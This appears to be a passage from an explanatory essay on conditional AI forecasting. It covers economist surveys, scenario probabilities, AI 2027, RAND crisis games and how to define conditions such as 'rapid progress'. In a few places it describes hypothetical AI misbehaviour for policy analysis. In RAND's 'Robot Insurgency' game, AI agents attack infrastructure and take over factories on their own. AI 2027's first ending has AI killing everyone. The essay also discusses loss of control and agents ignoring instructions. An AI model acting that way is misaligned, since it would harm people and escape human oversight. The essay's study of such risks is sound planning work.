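Two economists' growth forecasts can differ because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve or about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. In 2025 the economist Cunningham argued that the disagreement was mostly about the technology. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variance in the forecasts, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average.

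They had asked for a range as well as a best guess only for the rapid scenario and for the forecast with no condition. From these they worked out what each person must believe about the slow and moderate scenarios together, which they treated as one. The economists' variance divides into four parts:

| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2025–29 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
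| Disagreement among economists about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement among economists about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario is far larger than disagreement about which scenario will occur. An invented example in the paper shows that the opposite result was possible. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and another gives it 10%, but both expect it to raise growth from about 2% to 6% or 8%. In this example, disagreement about which scenario will occur accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement within scenarios accounts for 3%.

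The 0.3% is the variance in economists' probabilities for rapid progress, multiplied by the square of the gap in average growth between the two scenarios. It can therefore be small even if economists disagree about the pace of AI, as long as they expect the pace to have a modest effect on growth. The published figures imply a gap of about one percentage point, so an economist who gives rapid progress a 5% chance and one who gives it 25% would differ by just 0.2 points in their overall growth forecasts.

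The economists disagreed most about the probabilities of slow and moderate progress, so combining the two also hides some disagreement about the technology. This probably doesn't change the result, because their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. A rough calculation suggests that separating the scenarios would add about 2% of the total variance, still far below 16%.

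Economists disagree much more about the rapid-progress scenario than about the others. Of the 16.1% that comes from disagreement within scenarios, rapid progress contributes 5.6 points despite having only a 14% probability. But slow and moderate progress contribute the other 10.5 points, and in those scenarios differences over immigration or trade could matter as much as AI. Karger and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their case when they conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of highly capable AI. They acknowledge that people may have pictured different things when they read the same description.

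Using the pace of AI progress as a scenario's condition would remove little of the uncertainty about economic growth. The standard deviation of growth in 2025–29 would fall by 9% if economists learned that progress would not be rapid, and rise by about a third if they learned that it would be. For 2045–49, the median economist gives growth under rapid progress a 10% chance of being below 1% and a 10% chance of being above 7%. A headline of "3.5% growth if AI progress is rapid" leaves out that range.

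### Probabilities for the scenarios only

A much simpler design gives a probability to each scenario but not to the events within it. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), written for European decision-makers, has three "projections" for the next 36 months that differ only in how fast AI capabilities improve. In August 2026 the institute gave Plateau a 5% probability, Continued Pace 50% and Accelerated Pace 45%.

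It then uses these figures to sort 33 proposed measures. Twenty, such as building a system of verifiable digital identity, are "no regret", meaning they are worth doing under any projection. Eight are labelled "Conditional (95%)" because they make sense if progress either continues or accelerates (50% + 45%). The other five, including emergency taxes in case income from labour taxes collapses, make sense only if progress accelerates and are labelled 45%.

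An official can understand this practical format in a minute, but it makes the 45% easy to misread. That figure is the probability of accelerated progress, not of a collapse in tax revenue. The appliedAI Institute says a fiscal crisis could happen under that projection. If the chance of a crisis there were 20%, the joint probability would be 45% × 20%, or 9%. Whether to prepare the taxes also depends on what the preparation costs and how much harm it would prevent.

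The 45% for Accelerated Pace and the economists' 14% for their rapid scenario are compatible because the two scenarios set different conditions. The rapid scenario requires both robots that can fix plumbing and AI that can surpass the best human workers. Accelerated Pace requires gains that compound quickly, but very powerful systems need only become plausible. The forecasts also have different end dates and come from different people. A planner therefore can't attach a probability from one exercise to a scenario from the other just because both names suggest speed.

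### What the method requires

The scenarios need to be defined so that exactly one of them will come true, and the UK government's five are not. They also need a shared date. "AI progress is slow until 2028" and "AI progress is rapid by 2030" can both be true, so they can't both belong to a set of alternatives whose probabilities sum to 100%. If the scenarios are updated regularly, the end date needs to stay fixed as well. If a 36-month window moves forward with every update, a probability that stays at 45% for a year refers to a different period at the end of that year than at the start.

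The writers also need a way to classify futures that fit none of their descriptions. Both Karger and colleagues and the appliedAI Institute assign each future to the scenario it most resembles. This makes the probabilities add up to 100%, but it blurs the condition, because "if progress is rapid" then includes worlds that match only part of the rapid description. People making conditional forecasts have to keep those worlds in mind. Respondents who departed from the survey's descriptions usually imagined faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

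The alternative is a category called "none of these", with its own probability. This keeps the scenario descriptions specific, but nobody can say much about what happens in the futures it covers. Suppose an exercise gives slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 30%, 40% and 15%, and the chance of large job losses in each is 10%, 20% and 60%. The three scenarios contribute 3, 8 and 9 percentage points to the overall probability of large job losses, or 20 in total. The remaining 15% of futures could contribute anything from 0 to 15 points, so the overall probability is between 20% and 35%. This range is less convenient than a single number, but it reflects more accurately what the writers have worked out.

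### How well grounded the probabilities are

Critics of this approach doubt that experts know enough to give meaningful numbers. VipulNaik (2014), in *Claim*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that asking experts for dates by phone or online survey creates a false sense of precision. He cited work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock showing that unaided expert judgement has little value. Forecasters improve when they can learn from their mistakes, which is hard if the answer arrives decades later. He therefore wanted most effort to go into detailed scenarios, with numerical forecasts mainly for the near future.

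Tetlock also co-wrote the 2026 survey, which was designed to avoid several of these problems. He and his colleagues gave people historical data, paid them to think for hours, asked for their reasons and challenged inconsistent answers. These precautions are sensible, but they don't supply the missing knowledge, and the historical data may have introduced its own bias.

The probabilities also seem to change quickly. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers monthly surveys, received a shorter version of the same questionnaire. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, against 10% in the original survey. Some of the difference may come from who took part, and some from recent advances in AI. The median growth forecasts for 2025–29 barely differed. They were 2.5% in both surveys with no condition, and 3.0% against 3.3% under rapid progress. This is a good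 reason to publish the conditional forecasts separately from the scenario probabilities, so that readers can update the probabilities and keep the forecasts.

One reply to the critics is that numbers at least let people check who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare the groups' accuracy over time, and the questionnaire included some forecasts for 2026, such as unemployment in March, that give an early indication of accuracy. The conditional forecasts will be harder to score, because if the panel chooses "moderate" in 2030, nobody will be able to check the growth forecasts for slow and rapid progress.

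A commenter on VipulNaik's post asked why anyone should have to choose between scenarios and numbers. Using both seems right, since scenarios give the numbers something definite to refer to. But scenarios don't improve poorly founded numbers, and the same commenter wondered whether both methods might be useless.

The more persuasive reply is that a rough probability is often enough for a decision. In the earlier example, backup systems were a better choice than training if the probability of take-off was above 25%. Suppose "take-off" meant the rapid scenario in the survey. Three quarters of the economists gave it 20% or less, so they would choose training even though their estimates vary widely. In the February panel, a quarter of the economists gave it 30% or more and would choose backup systems. The government could then ask both groups for their reasons, which is a much narrower task than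 predicting the future of AI.

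## The case for studying a rapid-progress future in depth

Most of the economists in the 2026 survey considered rapid progress unlikely, but some planners would still spend much of their time on it. They argue that governments are less prepared for very fast progress than for anything slower, and would have almost no time to catch up once it began.

*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) argues that security officials should be ready for sudden advances in AI whether or not they expect them. It cites three cases, the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, in which American policymakers could see many of the underlying trends but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those trends might take. These cases show that officials can see a trend and still not have a plan for it, but they can't show how often planning for the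 worst helps, because people tend to forget the crises that officials prepared for but that never came.

Planners who favour depth also think that a broad set of scenarios makes decisions hard to see. The UK government's Take-Off scenario scores 1 out of 5 for security, while *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), presents security as a series of dated choices. By early 2026 in the story, a fictional American company has a model that speeds up its algorithmic research by 50%, but its defences would stop only low-priority attacks by capable hackers. Any rival that copied the model would get nearly the same speed-up. By mid-2026, Chinese intelligence is deciding whether to steal this model or wait for a better one, because the theft may work only once. From these details, but not from a score of 1, a reader can see that the company needed to start on stronger security long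 before the public had anything to worry about.

### How much effort a 15% future deserves

Suppose, with invented figures, that an office has 100 days to divide between planning for rapid progress, which has a 15% probability, and slower progress, which has 85%. Suppose each doubling of the days spent on a future brings the same gain if that future occurs, so going from 10 days to 20 helps as much as going from 20 to 40. The best plan then divides the days in proportion to each future's probability multiplied by its gain per doubling.

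| Gain per doubling if progress is rapid | Gain per doubling if it is slower | Probability × gain (rapid, slower) | Days for rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.5, 1.7 | 47 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.3, 1.7 | 15 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.15, 1.7 | 8 |

If planning does five times as much good under rapid progress as it does otherwise, a rapid-progress future with a 15% probability should get 47% of the planning effort. It should get 15% only if planning is equally useful in both futures.

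The gain from planning for rapid progress is the harm that planning can prevent, which may be much less than the total harm. If nobody could stop a disaster once rapid progress began, and nothing done beforehand would make it less likely, its size would be no reason to plan for it. RAND analysts argue that resilience matters more as AI risks become more severe and spread more easily. That is true as long as the resilient systems still work in a disaster that severe and widespread.

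Planning is also much cheaper than acting on the plan. A 15% chance of a take-off would be too low to justify building the backup systems in the earlier example, but the government could still pay a few engineers to design them. One reason RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* gives for such work is that the tools needed in a crisis must exist long before it arrives.

The weak point in the argument is that the 15% covers every kind of rapid progress, while a detailed scenario describes only one. If a plan would help in a tenth of the rapid futures, the chance that it helps is 1.5%, and probability × gain falls from 1.5 to 0.15. The plan would then deserve about 8 days instead of 47. The case for writing a detailed scenario therefore depends on whether its lessons apply to other rapid futures. Better security for AI models would probably help in those futures too, but a plan for dealing with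 one particular company may not.

### How *AI 2027* was written

Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote *AI 2027* with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team first wrote about the period up to mid-2025, then worked out what would happen next, step by step, until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and repeated the process. The UK government works almost in reverse, fixing the state of the world in 2030 and then writing a story that leads there.

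The team says it was not aiming for any particular ending. In the first one it reached, the United States and China race each other and AI eventually kills everyone. The team then wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. After several attempts, it wrote a second ending in which the US government slows down and puts more work into making AI safe. Readers should not treat the two endings as equally likely, because the team arrived at them in such different ways. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people also shaped the text.

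AI 2027 presents its scenario as a best guess and names predictive accuracy as its goal. This is a bigger claim than "if progress is rapid, this could follow". It is more confident about 2025 and 2026, which it could base on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and which readers can now compare with events. In the scenario's 2027, AI speeds up AI research and goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task. AI 2027 says this could happen up to about five times slower or faster, so a change that takes one year in the scenario might take as long as five years or as little as ten weeks.

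They compared their task to predicting how a third world war would go and called it impossible, but still worth attempting. Writing out the whole course of events made them notice questions and connections they had missed. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*, in which Lifland and his fellow organisers describe an earlier event, lists similar benefits. Participants wrote a five-stage story from the present to superintelligence, which could show some of them that a view was hard to make concrete or that two of their views didn't fit together. In groups of three, they then estimated how likely different outcomes would be if another person's story came true up to a given stage. Nearly all of the 23 people who gave feedback thought the workshop was a good use of time, and they generally preferred the writing to the discussion. Dean later helped to run a version without the probability estimates, which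 its organisers thought was an improvement. None of this feedback shows whether the stories were accurate.

Detail also gives critics something definite to disagree with. In the story, 200,000 copies of an AI programmer make the company's research about five times faster in March 2027. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* (2025) objects that AI companies are short of computing power for experiments, so extra programmers would mostly compete for the same chips. The reviewer expects a speed-up of 1.2 to 3 times. This disagreement is useful because researchers could study how much progress depends on chips and how much on programmers. The reviewer also points out that a concrete story can't show how unsure its authors are. Lifland's 80% range for the time needed to develop one of the skills an AI programmer would need ran from two weeks to 18 months.

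### Games that start after the crisis

RAND researchers study rapid-progress futures through exercises that place participants in the middle of one. Their "Day After" method comes from exercises on nuclear proliferation. In 1995 they also used it for a conflict between Iran and the United States, running the exercise six times in five months and revising it as they went (*Strategic Information Warfare*). A new series applies the method to AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) argues that the effects of AGI are too large and too uncertain for the US government to deal with mainly in advance. It concludes that the government will more likely make policy in response to crises, and so should practise responding to them.

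A game lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Between 10 and 16 players usually act as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. An expert briefs them on a crisis already under way in a world set 12 to 18 months from now but otherwise much like today's. They discuss what to recommend, the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected turn, and they discuss it again. Some groups also work backwards to ask what could have prevented the crisis. Notetakers record the judgements the discussion depended on, and the capabilities and ready-made plans that players wished they had.

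Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 games in about a year. They used nine scenarios and took more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at roughly 13 players a game. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. Two of RAND's 2026 reports each cover 26 games, but some games may appear in both because the reports share a scenario about business and civil society. RAND's report on five scenarios also includes games about energy in Europe and on the Korean peninsula.

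Smith and colleagues ran the "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times in 2025. It opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and have spread around the world, taking over factories.

The players struggled mainly because the best response depended on who the attacker was. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan. If the AI agents were out of control, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could not easily do both, so players in every game wanted a faster way to trace such attacks. They also wanted a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything, and backup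 systems for finance, food and health care. Some measures seemed worthwhile whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

Players in the economic games had different worries. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Girven and colleagues (2026) combine findings from 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by former officials, business and civil-society leaders, and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. An AI tool summarised the notes and people checked the result. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs faster than retraining programmes and unemployment benefits could respond. They also expected income tax revenue to fall just as more people needed support. Shenk and colleagues recommend that legislators approve emergency spending powers in advance, to take effect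 when job losses pass a set level.

### Economists working under an assumption

Economists have tried a similar exercise without the role-play. Convergence Analysis and Metaculus hosted Threshold 2030, a two-day conference in Boston in October 2024, where 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters worked through three assumed levels of AI capability in 2030. At the lowest level, AI is a stronger version of the systems of 2024 and still acts only when instructed. At the middle level, it outperforms people at 95% of well-defined tasks but needs supervision to combine them. At the highest level, it outperforms people at all mental work and could replace them in nearly any job. The attendees had to set aside their own views on which level was likely.

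On the first day they wrote more than 100 pages about wages, prices, law and politics at each level of AI. On the second, five groups drew diagrams linking measurable quantities, such as the length of clinical trials, to outcomes such as productivity. The groups then used the diagrams to predict some of these quantities for 2030, assuming the highest level of AI. In this exercise, an economist who expects large productivity gains has to say which obstacles will disappear and how anyone would know.

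The written answers ranged from modest unemployment at the lowest level to 40% unemployment and a universal basic income at the highest. But when Metaculus asked the same people for forecasts without assuming any scenario, they expected 9% fewer programmers by 2030, 6% more physicians and only a slight rise in world unemployment. The two sets of answers can be consistent if the attendees thought the highest level unlikely by 2030. Or people may write more dramatically than they forecast. To distinguish between these explanations, the hosts would need to know how likely each attendee considered the highest level.

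*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) replaces the discussion with a model that converts an assumed path of AI capabilities into paths for output, wages and unemployment up to 2030. The paper applies the model to scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth. A model like this leaves out most of the politics that the Boston attendees wrote about, but readers who disagree with an assumption can change it and see how the results differ.

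### Detail makes a story more convincing and less likely

A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of happening in full. Yet readers tend to find a story more believable as it gains detail. Tversky and Kahneman studied this mistake in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) and named it the conjunction fallacy. It breaks the rule that P(A and B) can never be greater than P(B), since every future that contains both A and B also contains B.

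In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to choose whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

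Professionals did no better when judging future events. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman divided 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, into two groups. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and its average answer was 0.14%. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would also be suspended, and its average was 0.47%. In a similar test, students put the probability of a North American flood that drowned over 1,000 people at 2.2%, and the probability of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%.

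Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are, and that their answer to the easier question raises their answer to the harder one. In the job-loss example from the beginning, someone who should say 12% (rapid progress and large job losses) would drift towards 60% (large job losses if progress is rapid). This effect would also distort the argument from stakes. If a gripping story moved a planner's probability for rapid progress from 15% to 40%, the 47 days in the first row of the planning table would become 77.

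The forecasters can be partly defended. Two separate groups gave the estimates, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the mention of Poland may have reminded one group of a danger that the other had overlooked. That would favour detailed scenarios. Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities. The Linda result is harder to defend, because each student saw both statements together.

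Training in statistics helps people avoid this error. When the researchers asked people to rate the two statements about Linda separately, 82% of ordinary students made the error, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. The error also becomes much less common when people think in numbers of cases instead of probabilities. Writers of a detailed scenario could therefore tell readers that out of 100 futures, perhaps 15 have rapid progress and one or two go much like the story.

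### Losing the "if"

People's conclusions in these exercises depend on an assumption that is easy to leave out when repeating them. The economists at Threshold 2030 were told to imagine AI that can do nearly any job, and a headline such as "Economists say unemployment could reach 40% by 2030" would omit that condition. Likewise, the players who warned that job losses would overwhelm the safety net were playing a game about an economic crisis caused by AI. The economists in the 2026 survey were not given such a crisis, and they expected a gradual decline in work even under rapid progress.

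Many people took the title of *AI 2027* as a date for AGI, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to prevent misunderstandings. When they published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving is 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with no chance before then. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive that year, and the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%.

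Writers can reduce the problem by stating the assumption in the title and in every sentence that gives a result, though they can't control what journalists do with it.

### What games are evidence of

A game records what its players thought of in two hours, which is not necessarily what would happen. Of the 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency games, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. In one game, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Officials in a real crisis would have more information, more time and more to lose.

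Players' beliefs also affect their advice. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in their own *Infinite Potential* report, describe six games in which China launches a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year and an American company then claims to have got there first. Players who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Because players gave opposite advice on the same facts, a different group of players could have produced a different majority.

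A game's design also influences its findings. The players in Robot Insurgency concluded that tracing the attack was vital, but RAND had written the first half so that nobody knew who the attacker was. The conflicts among the possible responses are more informative, because the design did not guarantee them.

Girven replies that the aim is "not prediction but preparedness". This is partly fair. A fire drill is useful without predicting a fire, and players who discover that nobody has a list of which systems to switch off have found a real gap. But preparation costs money, and a game can't show whether this gap matters more than many others, even if it is repeated with similar players.

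More games could at least test whether what the players requested would help them. Smith and colleagues suggest running Robot Insurgency again with players able to trace the attack quickly, to see whether this helps as much as the earlier groups expected.

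## What the condition should contain

People who run a scenario exercise can't test what they have already assumed in its condition, so it matters what they mean by "rapid progress". It can mean that AI systems become far more capable, that people and firms use them widely, or that governments let companies build and sell them without much restriction. These often happen together, but they can happen separately. For example, a government could ban an AI doctor that outperforms human doctors, and firms could take ten years to reorganise around software that worked on the day they bought it.

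### Capability, use and permission

The scenarios in the 2026 economists' survey covered only what AI can do. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) also defines transformative AI by capability alone, as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people and would automate all human labour "if implemented". This definition leaves open whether anyone uses the AI.

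Suppose a condition includes wide adoption as well as high capability. In this invented example, AI becomes highly capable in 20 of 100 futures, and firms adopt it widely in 8 of those 20. Economic growth doubles in 6 of the 8 futures with wide adoption and in 1 of the other 12.

- P(growth doubles | AI is highly capable) = 7/20 = 35%
- P(growth doubles | AI is highly capable and widely used) = 6/8 = 75%

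Both figures are correct, but a report that gave only the 75% would be partly circular, because the condition assumes that firms will adopt AI quickly. Whether they will is one of the hardest questions about AI's economic effects. The economists in the survey expected modest growth mainly because new technologies spread slowly. Telling them to assume wide use removes their main reason for doubt, so a report shouldn't present their higher forecasts as a discovery about AI.

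The circularity is only partial, because growth does not double in 2 of the 8 futures with wide use. Wide use is a good condition for some other questions. A finance ministry might want to know how much income tax it would lose if firms replaced a third of their office staff with AI. It can assume that they do, as long as nobody reads the answer as a forecast that they will.

A forecaster can also set the condition on the inputs to AI. *AI 2030*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, starts from continued growth in computing power and examines what this growth would require and imply for investment, data, hardware and energy. Inputs are easier to measure than capability, but a forecaster still needs a separate argument about how much capability the extra computing power will produce.

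### Tests of a good condition

A good condition has a deadline. Without one, "AI surpasses human experts" can never be shown to be false, because it might still happen later. Adding "by the end of 2030" fixes this, but the condition is then met whether AI surpasses experts in January 2027 or in December 2030. By the end of 2030, the economy would have had almost four years to respond in the first case and almost no time in the second.

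Someone with no stake in the answer should also be able to observe whether the condition holds. Even careful forecasters find it difficult to write conditions that meet this test. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit that published *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", which it defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so an outsider would have to guess what the company would do.

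The AI Futures Project therefore also uses a measurable stand-in, coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Even this is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4, but employees of an AI company may well overestimate. Since estimates of current uplift range from about 1 to 4, people will probably also disagree about whether it has reached 20.

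A clear measure can also fail to track what it was chosen to track. The AI Futures Project picked a particular survey to measure how much the public cared about AI, and the survey has shown no change. The project's forecasters think AI has become much more salient and wonder whether they should have chosen a different measure. They may be right, but anyone who changes a measure after seeing the result will be suspected of choosing the new one because it supports their view.

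Finally, the condition should leave open the outcome people want to ask about. The UK government's Take-Off scenario has the highest possible score for labour displacement, so it would be pointless to ask how likely large-scale displacement is given Take-Off.

Here is a condition that does fairly well on all four tests:

*On 31 December 2030, a panel named in advance finds that AI systems on public sale can do at least 90% of a published list of office tasks as well as an experienced professional, for no more than the professional's pay.*

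The condition has a date and a judge, and it doesn't mention jobs, growth or how many firms use the systems. But the words "on public sale" make it depend on government permission as well as technology. If a government kept the best systems off the market, the panel would have to say that the condition had not been met, even though the technology existed. Without those words, the panel might have to judge systems it couldn't try. The writers have to accept one of these problems, but they can tell readers which one they chose.

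### Learning that progress was rapid and making it rapid

Even a well-worded condition can mislead a government deciding whether to speed AI up, because learning that progress has been rapid is also evidence about the rest of the world. It suggests, for instance, that no war cut off the supply of chips, that power stations kept up with demand and that regulators did not step in.

The following invented example has 1,000 futures. In 400 of them, a war, a shortage or strict regulation disrupts AI development. Each of these also makes a recession more likely. For simplicity, the pace of AI itself has no effect on recessions.

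| | Futures | With a recession | With rapid progress | With rapid progress and a recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 400 | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| No disruption | 600 | 60 | 180 | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 260 | 200 | 28 |

The overall probability of a recession is 26%. Given rapid AI progress, it is 28/200, or 14%. The risk is lower because 90% of the rapid futures have no disruption, compared with 60% of all futures. Progress itself does nothing to prevent recessions here, but an official might wrongly conclude that it nearly halves the risk and ask for subsidies to speed it up.

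If the government could make progress rapid in all 1,000 futures without changing anything else, the probability of a recession would still be 26%. Statisticians often write this as P(recession | do(rapid)), where "do" means that someone causes the condition instead of learning that it holds. The 14% is the right figure for an investor who has seen rapid progress and wants to know what else to expect, while a government deciding whether to cause rapid progress needs the 26%.

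Nobody can speed up AI without changing anything else. Subsidising chip factories, scrapping safety rules and preventing a war over Taiwan might each do it, with very different side effects. A question about speeding up AI therefore has to specify which action is being considered.

Rapid progress can also undermine the conditions it is evidence for. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, expect AGI to make war more likely. They ask readers to imagine being Russia when the United States invents AGI and Russia's exports and military power are suddenly at risk. If they are right, learning in 2030 that AI has advanced quickly is evidence that there has been less war so far, but it may also be a reason to expect more war later.

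### "As fast as is technically feasible"

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its future forecasts would be conditional on AI going "as fast as is technically feasible", assuming, for example, that no government intervenes to slow it down. It admitted that it had been unclear about this. Its supporting documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but the forecasters had not thought much about it, and some had explicitly assumed that there would be none. Readers who compared two forecasters' dates might therefore have been comparing forecasts based on different assumptions.

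This condition fixes what people allow and leaves AI's capability open. If the remaining technical problems turn out to be very hard, AI development could go as fast as is feasible and still make slow progress. The survey's rapid scenario instead fixed capability, without specifying how the world got there.

The forecasters published a simple model that shows how the assumption enters the calculation. It takes coding uplift minus one, so that no speed-up counts as zero, and assumes that this doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months. If new rules lengthened the doubling time to 8 months, it would take about 34 months.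 The model has no term for the chance of such rules because the condition excludes them.

The full model can also predict the Automated Coder's arrival from the length of tasks that AI can complete or from the revenue of AI companies. All three methods give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, although the forecasters say they may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views. The agreement isn't evidence about the chance of a slowdown, because all three methods assume that there won't be one.

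The overall probability depends heavily on the chance that the condition fails. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, gives a 60% chance that an Automated Coder arrives by January 2030 if nothing other than technical difficulty slows AI down. Suppose there is a 50% chance that something else does slow it down, and that an Automated Coder would then have only a 20% chance of arriving by that date. The overall probability is (50% × 60%) + (50% × 20%), or 40%.

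In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and in September it paused the training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. A two-week pause hardly affects a forecast for 2030, but these pauses show that the expected course of events is at least slightly slower than the fastest feasible one. The gap is larger for forecasters who expect longer pauses.

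It is less clear whether a pause of this kind breaks the condition. Halstead thinks it plausible that alignment problems, in which AI systems don't reliably do what their developers intend, will hold up progress towards an Automated Coder. Time spent fixing them might count as part of the technical work, since engineers can't hand their work to an agent that ignores its instructions, or as a slowdown the company chose. An outsider would struggle to decide which, so "as fast as is technically feasible" is a poor condition. If an Automated Coder failed to arrive on time, a forecaster could always say that the world hadn't gone as fast as it could.

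A list of excluded events would be easier to check. It could rule out government limits on the computing power used for training and pauses of more than a month by any leading company. Still, the AI Futures Project has a good reason to assume no slowdowns. It thinks such a forecast is more informative than one that mixes in guesses about their size, and readers can add their own guesses, as in the 40% example.

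### Assuming a recommended policy

A month earlier, the same group, AI Futures Project, had published *AI 2040*, a scenario with nearly the opposite assumption. Subtitled *Plan A*, it describes what the group thinks governments should do. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Plan A has the United States make only good choices, while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart it when it has reason to, according to Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing (*Introducing Plan A*, Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The plan therefore has to explain why China would agree to a deal. Its explanation is that China shares many American worries about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. The deal also has to work between governments that don't trust each other. Inspectors find an estimated 98.5% of existing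 AI chips and move them to data centres that both sides can audit, and the plan assumes that China is secretly using the rest.

This is a sensible way to build a condition for policy advice, because it sets the part that readers are supposed to influence to its best value and makes the writers argue for everything else. The two parts aren't perfectly separate, though, and assuming good choices can hide the question of whether real politicians would make them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the scenario depends on American politicians accepting by 2028 that there is a race with China to superintelligence, and that it leaves out the possibility of a government takeover of the AI companies.

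80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, gives the writers' probability that Plan A or something like it will happen as 5–20%. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even given Plan A. The probability that the world adopts the plan and still has a total catastrophe is therefore about 0.75–3%. The 5–20% estimate may change. Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* says that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, but it doesn't give the new figure.

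Comparing the 15% with Kokotajlo's view that people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current race conditions probably makes the plan look more effective than it is. Someone who learned that the two governments had signed such a deal would also learn that their leaders took the danger seriously, that they could cooperate and that the inspections were workable. Catastrophe would be less likely in such a world even if the deal itself achieved little. A campaigner needs to know how likely catastrophe would be if the deal went through in a world that would not otherwise have had it, and that probability could be well above 15%. Kokotajlo may have meant to estimate this, but readers can't tell from "given Plan A" alone.

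In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036–37, but people are far richer than before because a "citizens' dividend" pays them a share of the gains from AI. The dividend is one of the good choices included in the condition, so the scenario can't show whether governments would share the gains, although readers can use it to see whether governments could afford to.

To choose a policy, readers would also need the alternatives to Plan A worked out in the same way. The scenario includes several, such as Plan S, which aims for a longer delay. In the comments on the announcement, the AI Futures Project said that Plan S might be better than Plan A. But Kokotajlo wrote these alternatives in less detail and left their endings ambiguous, so readers can't compare what would happen under them with what would happen under Plan A.

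### A chain of ten conditions

Forecasters sometimes split one large event into steps and estimate each step on the condition that the earlier ones have happened. For three steps, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used this method in 2023 for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less, and its judges put the chance of developing it by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took the definition to require that such systems already be in large-scale use, and called this "transformative AGI". The last column of the table shows the product of the probabilities up to and including each step.

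| Step, by 2043 | Probability given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
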